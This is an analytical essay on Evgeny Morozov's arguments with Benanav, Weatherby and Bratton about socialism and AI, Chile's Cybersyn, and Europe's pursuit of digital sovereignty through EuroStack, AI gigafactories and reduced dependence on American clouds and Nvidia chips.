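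Morozov's most specific objection to the plan is that its firms would consider care and sustainability only in terms of their accounts. Firms must stay within a budget, and one that keeps failing can lose control of its production to outside administrators. He argues that efficiency would therefore still govern how firms pursued every goal, including care.

Morozov is right that competitive pressure would remain. If the bakery spent its whole budget on shorter shifts and the bread got worse, customers would leave and it would receive fewer points. But a bakery with enough customers would still have to economise without having any reason to maximise its surplus, since unspent points would expire. It could spend them on better flour or easier work, where a capitalist bakery might pay its owners. Benanav wants people to weigh efficiency against other goals, and he never promised to abolish it.

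Morozov's city clinics would also have budgets. He asks what it would mean to pursue care "caringly" rather than efficiently, and admits that nobody really knows, because people have not yet developed the forms of life in which they could find out. That may be a good reason to experiment, but it gives a clinic no way to decide whether to hire another nurse or buy another server.

### Weatherby's third position

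Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, thinks both men neglect ideology. In *Automate the C-Suite*, his contribution to the exchange, he argues that AI carries an economic theory because machine learning comes from the mathematics of optimisation, which developed after the Second World War together with the free-market economics that is still dominant. An example of this mathematics is George Dantzig's simplex algorithm, which finds the best value of a single objective within a set of constraints.

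Weatherby agrees with Benanav that no algorithm can settle a trade-off between several goals, so the choice has to be political, and with Morozov that markets and optimisation have created new culture and new values. But Morozov's collectively governed AI sounds to him much like Benanav's democratic boards, except that it would be built from below, and he finds no path from the present to either.

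Weatherby also thinks AI companies already run the kind of experiments Morozov wants. His example is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a version of its model Claude managed an office vending machine. Claude ordered a live fish, gave away a PlayStation and failed to make a profit. Anthropic then added a second model as chief executive, which lectured the first about discipline and did not help much. Weatherby concludes that the logic of AI points towards replacing executives, though he does not expect this to happen and is not proposing it.

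Project Vend's failed vending machine is odd evidence that executives are redundant. Morozov replied that management is the least important part of a modern chief executive's job, which consists mainly of telling stories that persuade investors. The project does expose a weakness in Morozov's own proposal, because it shows that experimenting with AI does not make it any less corporate. Whether his projects would be different depends on who pays for them and who can stop them, which are the questions Benanav keeps asking.

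### Why would anyone want it?

Morozov considers Benanav's questions secondary. His main question is whether socialists can offer a life with AI that people would prefer to the capitalist one. His answer is worldmaking, his term for using technology to create new practices, abilities and aims instead of choosing among existing ones. For example, someone who builds a prototype with a coding agent such as Claude Code is doing serious work within limits, but may also discover what is worth building while doing it.

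This leads Morozov back to Karl Marx, who placed the realm of freedom beyond necessary labour but also hoped that workers could find some freedom within it. Morozov thinks Benanav has settled on two separate realms, with work in the firms and free creation mostly in the Free Sector. Defenders of capitalism offer something more attractive, which is freedom in the market itself, as entrepreneurs and consumers. Morozov quotes the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, who wrote in 1991 that the market economy "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything". In their view, even an all-knowing planner could not produce things that nobody has imagined yet.

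This explains the appeal of capitalism better than a comparison of two ways to allocate steel does. It also explains why Morozov has lost interest in the socialist calculation debate. It is a weaker argument against Benanav, because the firms, volunteers and start-ups in his proposal would also be free to invent things. Workers in his system may experiment on the job too, so the line between the two realms is less strict than Morozov makes it.

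Morozov says that the only motive he can find in Benanav's essays is fear of ecological collapse. He suspects that most people would rather colonise Mars than hold meetings about which lights to turn off. This is unfair to the second essay. Benanav refuses to say in it which values people should put first, but he describes a life that many would want. Everyone has free housing, health care and childcare, and the public housing can be beautiful. Neighbourhoods have pools, saunas and gardens. Firms remove dull tasks or share them out, and people have time and equipment to build robots for fun. He also addresses the problem of meetings by letting workers decide most things about their own jobs after consulting the people affected.

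Morozov is right that Benanav does not explain how enough people would come to want this life badly enough to fight for it, when so many already enjoy what Silicon Valley sells them. Morozov also accused him of saying nothing about how to get there. Benanav addressed this after the exchange in a May 2026 report, *Beyond capitalism*, which proposes a sequence of major reforms, each of which would shift the balance of power and make the next one easier. The first reform would still need a majority or a movement behind it, and Morozov has not described such a majority or movement for his own projects either.

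Morozov admits that his change of mind is partly autobiographical. He once believed that the left could win the calculation debate with better planning tools, but by 2020, he says, "the scales had fallen". Benanav dismisses Daniel Saros's scheme, which Morozov had praised, as unsuitable, and Morozov concedes that he may be right. Morozov also accepts, up to a point, the complaint that Benanav wanted blueprints and got a "mood board". He now thinks that even the best blueprint can't show people what is worth wanting. He says he eventually solved many of the puzzles from his 2019 essay, but that the solutions mattered less than he had hoped. He does not set them out, though a city that wanted to build one of his local models would need some of them as soon as it drew up a budget.

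## What does he make of Europe's drive for digital sovereignty?

European governments want digital sovereignty, the capacity of a state or region to decide on the digital technology it depends on. In particular, they want to depend less on American technology. A city that built its own AI model, for example, would probably train it on American chips and might have to run it on an American company's computers. Morozov shares the worry but finds the aim too narrow. He told Lima (2023), in an interview for Le Monde Diplomatique Brasil, that fighting for technological sovereignty is useless without also fighting for economic sovereignty. He asked what a country gains by freeing itself from Google if it still depends on J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs and the IMF. Such a country might own its servers but still have to cut the services that run on them when its lenders demand it.

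### What Chile wanted from Cybersyn

Morozov draws this lesson from Chile. Salvador Allende's government nationalised many companies in the early 1970s but didn't have enough trained managers to run them. CORFO, the state agency responsible for these companies, started Cybersyn to make up for the shortage. Fernando Flores, a young official there, had read the work of Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, and wrote to him. As Morozov told Veiga (2023) in an interview for the Argentine newspaper Página/12, Beer had no connection with Latin America or the left. He had learned many of his methods at a large British steel company.

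Factories sent information to the government by telex, a network of connected typewriters, and Beer's software helped officials interpret it. If a textile mill's output suddenly fell, officials could find out quickly and decide what to do. Morozov stresses that people made the final decisions. He also says Cybersyn was meant to manage companies rather than plan an economy.

Chile also wanted to be free of foreign suppliers. The American company ITT controlled the country's telephone system and worked against Allende before and after his election. Morozov says that the CIA could listen to the government's conversations, and that Allende nationalised ITT's Chilean business despite the company's resistance. According to dependency theory, a country that has to license technology from abroad keeps paying for it and has little influence over how it develops. Chile therefore tried to set up an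 organisation within the Andean Pact, a South American trade bloc, that would let member countries get advanced technology without paying everything that ITT and other multinationals asked.

The engineers never completed Cybersyn as they had imagined. The military overthrew Allende in September 1973, and Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship ended the project. Flores, who had become a minister, was with Allende during the attack on the presidential palace and spent the next three years in prison camps. Others emigrated to Europe and continued their work with Beer.

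The coup supports Morozov's view that control over technology cannot protect a country that is weak in other ways. But the word "useless" is too strong, because Chile's engineers used imported computers and a British consultant's methods while the country was still economically dependent, and Morozov admires what they did. His claim to Lima that people have to think about the two kinds of sovereignty together is easier to defend.

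Morozov wants the left today to build a "nonmarket modernist project", a phrase from the title of his 2023 interview with Jacobin. It is modernist because he wants the left to use advanced technology instead of rejecting it. He explained the nonmarket part in São Paulo, where he said that controlling the corporations that had hijacked the internet was not enough and that people had to rebuild it as a cooperative space outside the market (Santini, Souza and Foletto, 2023). He thought the Global South could lead this effort.

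He offers The Syllabus, which he built with a handful of developers and a small budget, as proof that this is possible. He told Lima that libraries and museums could do the same without 300 engineers or five billion dollars, and that they have no excuse not to try. That is fair for a service that recommends articles, but AI infrastructure is much more expensive. *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe*, a study for the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung (Saari and Wu, 2026), includes an estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about 50 billion dollars to build.

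### Sovereignty as a product

In November 2025, Le Monde diplomatique published Morozov's essay "Sovereignty for sale", which he described on Bluesky as being "on the emptiness of sovereignty rhetoric behind 'sovereign AI'". Sovereign AI usually means models or computing capacity presented as being under national or regional control. France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin the same month and, according to the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025), launched a task force to define the term.

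*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper that compares AI with the history of oil, describes how companies now sell "sovereign" AI factories, clouds and language models to governments. It warns that these companies may end up defining sovereignty on their own terms.

Morozov wrote about the American side of this trade in an essay for ALAI's *Pax Silica* (2026), an issue of a Latin American magazine. Pax Silica is also the name of the Trump administration's alliance of countries that matter to the supply of chips and AI, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Morozov thinks the alliance offers its members orderly access to chips, energy and cloud computing on American terms. He also cites an order that Trump signed in July 2025 to promote exports of complete packages, from hardware and cloud services to models and applications. A country that buys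 the whole package finds it hard to replace any part of it, and Morozov thinks the United States is really selling this dependence.

The essay has one sentence on Europe. Morozov says Europe plays the same game as America's other allies, "with better rhetoric and worse results", because it talks about its regulatory power and then bargains quietly in the name of competitiveness. He doesn't say which bargains he means, though the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties would fit.

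He gives more detail about Latin America, where OpenAI and Sur Energy have signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina that could cost 25 billion dollars. Argentina would supply land, energy and permits, while control over the models and the cloud would stay abroad. Morozov fears that sovereignty will come to mean the right to host other people's machines. He says this about Latin America, but some Europeans also want to offer American cloud companies permits and cheap French nuclear power in return for access to the best models.

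### Two versions of EuroStack

In *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives That Don’t Help Europe*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) calls such deals "horrifying and unnecessary". She speaks for the EuroStack Initiative Foundation, which nearly 500 companies support. EuroStack is a proposal to build European capacity at every layer of digital technology, from chips to AI. Its supporters disagree about what this capacity is for.

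Francesca Bria, who started the EuroStack project, is closer to Morozov. In 2018 she and Morozov published *Rethinking the Smart City*, on how cities can control their technology. She also worked on this problem when she was Barcelona's chief technology officer. The city changed its purchasing rules to favour open-source software and public control of data, and set up Decidim, an online platform for citizens' proposals and debates. In *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, Bria says that 70 per cent of the city's decisions came from citizens' deliberation, but she does not break the figure down.

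Bria wants EuroStack to serve democracy, the climate and workers' rights. She calls for public investment and for governments to buy European, and she warns against "sovereignty-washing". She would ask of every sovereign AI deal who controls the hardware, whose security laws apply, whether the seller can refuse a foreign government's demand for data, and who gets the profits. But most of the builders she praises are private companies, such as the cloud provider OVH and the AI developer Mistral.

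Caffarra has a narrower aim, which is for European suppliers to meet more of Europe's demand. She wants this for the sake of "value capture and growth", and says outright that the motive is not democracy or European values. She doesn't want to exclude American companies or copy everything they have built. She thinks the Bertelsmann Foundation's estimate of 300 billion euros for a European stack is too low, and takes it as proof that nobody will build one all at once. She also thinks private companies and investors have to lead, because the EU is too slow and divided to do so. Airbus, for example, has chosen the French cloud provider Scaleway.

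Morozov agrees with both of them that Europe depends too much on American companies and that rules alone won't change this. Caffarra also shares his complaint about European savings. She says billions go to American venture capitalists each year, and she wants investors to put the money into European companies instead. But a European Google would also build whatever is profitable, which was Morozov's objection to ten smaller Googles. A democratic government would have more power over a company based in Europe, but Caffarra does not want governments to lead.

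It is harder to say how far Morozov disagrees with Bria. She wants public purposes to guide a largely commercial industry, while he wants some technology taken out of the market altogether. Both would support a city running its own open-source software. It is less clear whether he would support EuroStack as a whole, and the fullest account of what he has said about it comes from an opponent.

### The quarrel in Venice

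The opponent is Benjamin Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, whose 2015 book *The Stack* inspired the EuroStack plan. In 2025 he joined Morozov, the AI researcher Kate Crawford and the architect Marina Otero Verzier on a panel about EuroStack that Bria helped organise at the Venice Architecture Biennale. Afterwards, in *Is European AI A Lost Cause?*, Bratton accused European critics of talking the continent out of building anything. He compared them to the campaigners who turned Germany against nuclear power. Germany now emits about seven times as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as France, which kept its reactors.

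According to Bratton, Morozov wants strong European AI, but only on terms like Cybersyn's, which would push large private platforms aside. Bratton considers those terms impossible to meet, so he doesn't count Morozov as a supporter of building a European AI stack. He writes that he himself was probably the only panellist in favour of building one.

Bria replied that Europe's trouble came from three decades of policy. Governments limited public investment and state aid while the United States paid for much of the research behind Silicon Valley, and European startups moved to where the venture capital was. Cybernetic Forests' *Is the Media Studies Cabal in the Room With Us Right Now?* explains the loss of talent more simply, by the better pay and lower taxes in the United States. Bria defends Morozov as a thinker Europe needs, but she doesn't say what he thinks of EuroStack.

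Bria explains the past better than Bratton does. Bratton shows that critics wrote a great deal, but not that they stopped anyone from investing. His nuclear comparison also fits poorly, because Germany closed working power stations and Europe had no comparable AI industry to close. He is more convincing when he says that Europe can impose so many conditions on AI that nobody builds it. Morozov is open to this criticism because his conditions include a different economy, and he has not said which parts of a European system he would accept in the meantime.

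Bratton would prefer that Europeans focus on using AI widely rather than on building all the infrastructure for it. Bria answers that this would only spread dependence more efficiently. American law can force American companies to hand over data even when they store it in Europe.

### What the money buys

The European Commission presented a technological sovereignty package in early June 2026. Caffarra says it was disappointing and notes that no rule requires anyone to buy European. The EU also plans up to seven large AI computing centres, called gigafactories, and intends 10 billion euros of public money to attract 20 billion from private investors. Jacobin's *Tech Companies Can’t Build Public Digital Sovereignty* (2026) argues that public institutions may gain little autonomy from a policy that relies so heavily on private capital.

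The sums are also small by the industry's standards. At 50 billion dollars per gigawatt, all seven gigafactories together would provide less than one gigawatt. Amazon is planning 2.2 gigawatts at a single site in Indiana.

Saari and Wu traced the public money and found two ways in which Europe stays dependent. They call the first "handover blindness". European developers train large models on public supercomputers, such as Leonardo in Italy and LUMI in Finland. When a model is ready for customers, the developer usually moves it to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which have the computers to run it and customers who might buy it. American companies then earn money every time somebody uses a model that the public partly paid to train.

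The other dependence is on Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips. Saari and Wu examined 19 alternative AI cloud providers in Europe, many of which advertise their sovereignty, and found that about 78 per cent had strategic partnerships with Nvidia. The partnerships give them preferential access to chips and sometimes investment. But Nvidia brings out a new product every 12 to 18 months, which lowers the value of the chips the providers have bought on credit. Many of the largest providers survive by renting spare capacity to the American cloud companies they are supposed to replace. Saari and Wu say it is only a slight exaggeration to say that Europe is exchanging its dependence on American clouds for dependence on Nvidia.

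This is good evidence for Morozov's claim that the rhetoric is empty, though it has limits. The sample is small and includes American companies such as CoreWeave, and a partnership with Nvidia does not give Nvidia control. Saari and Wu think better policy could help. They would have governments invest first in energy and the electricity grid, because these remain useful if demand for AI falls. Governments would also buy chips slightly behind the newest ones, use more than one supplier, and pool European demand on a common platform.

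### Being harder to cut off

Few serious supporters of sovereignty expect Europe to make everything itself. In *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency*, Alemanno (2026) defines sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and influence their terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some scholars consider complete AI sovereignty an illusion and would aim for resilience to shocks instead. On this view, a European data centre full of American chips is acceptable as long as Europe is harder to cut off than before.

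Europe does risk losing access to American AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 30 June Euronews published an opinion piece titled *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026).

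Depending on Nvidia's chips is less dangerous for Europe than depending on a rented American cloud, even though both suppliers are American. If Washington cut Europe off completely, a hospital that used an American model over the internet could lose it the same day. It might lose an open model almost as fast if the model ran in an American company's data centre, even one in Frankfurt. But if a European company ran the open model on its own Nvidia chips, the hospital could probably carry on. The company would have trouble buying new chips, and its old ones would gradually fall behind, but Saari and Wu give AI hardware a market life of two to six years, which would leave time to find another supplier.

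This is a strong reply to the idea that sovereignty without economic independence is useless. Morozov might answer that Europe would only be delaying the problem, and he does write that China treats dependence as a weakness to overcome while most governments only manage it. But he admits that China's approach is hard to copy, and a few years' supply would still matter a great deal to the hospital.

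The goal of resilience still leaves open what Europe should build. The economist Cecilia Rikap, whom Giussani (2026) interviewed in *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants*, complains that people marvel at AI without asking who develops it and for what purposes. Governments could address those questions by making their 10 billion euros for the gigafactories conditional on reserving some capacity for hospitals, schools and cities. Those users would also have to be allowed to run models there. When Saari and Wu published their study in May 2026, policymakers were still discussing how far the gigafactories could be used for anything but training.
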